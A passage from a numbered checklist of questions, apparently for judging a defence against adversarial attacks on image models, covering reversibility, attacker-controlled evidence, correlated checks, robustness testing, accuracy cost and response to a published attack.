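2. Can the operator make that action smaller, slower or reversible at an acceptable cost to honest users?
3. Which evidence behind the decision is out of the attacker's control, and what happens when that evidence is missing?
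4. When an attack beats one check, how often does it also beat the next?
5. Which changes to the image did the robustness tests cover, and did the testers know the full defence?
6. How much accuracy on ordinary images did the defence cost?
7. If someone published a working attack tonight, who would notice, and what could they switch off by morning?
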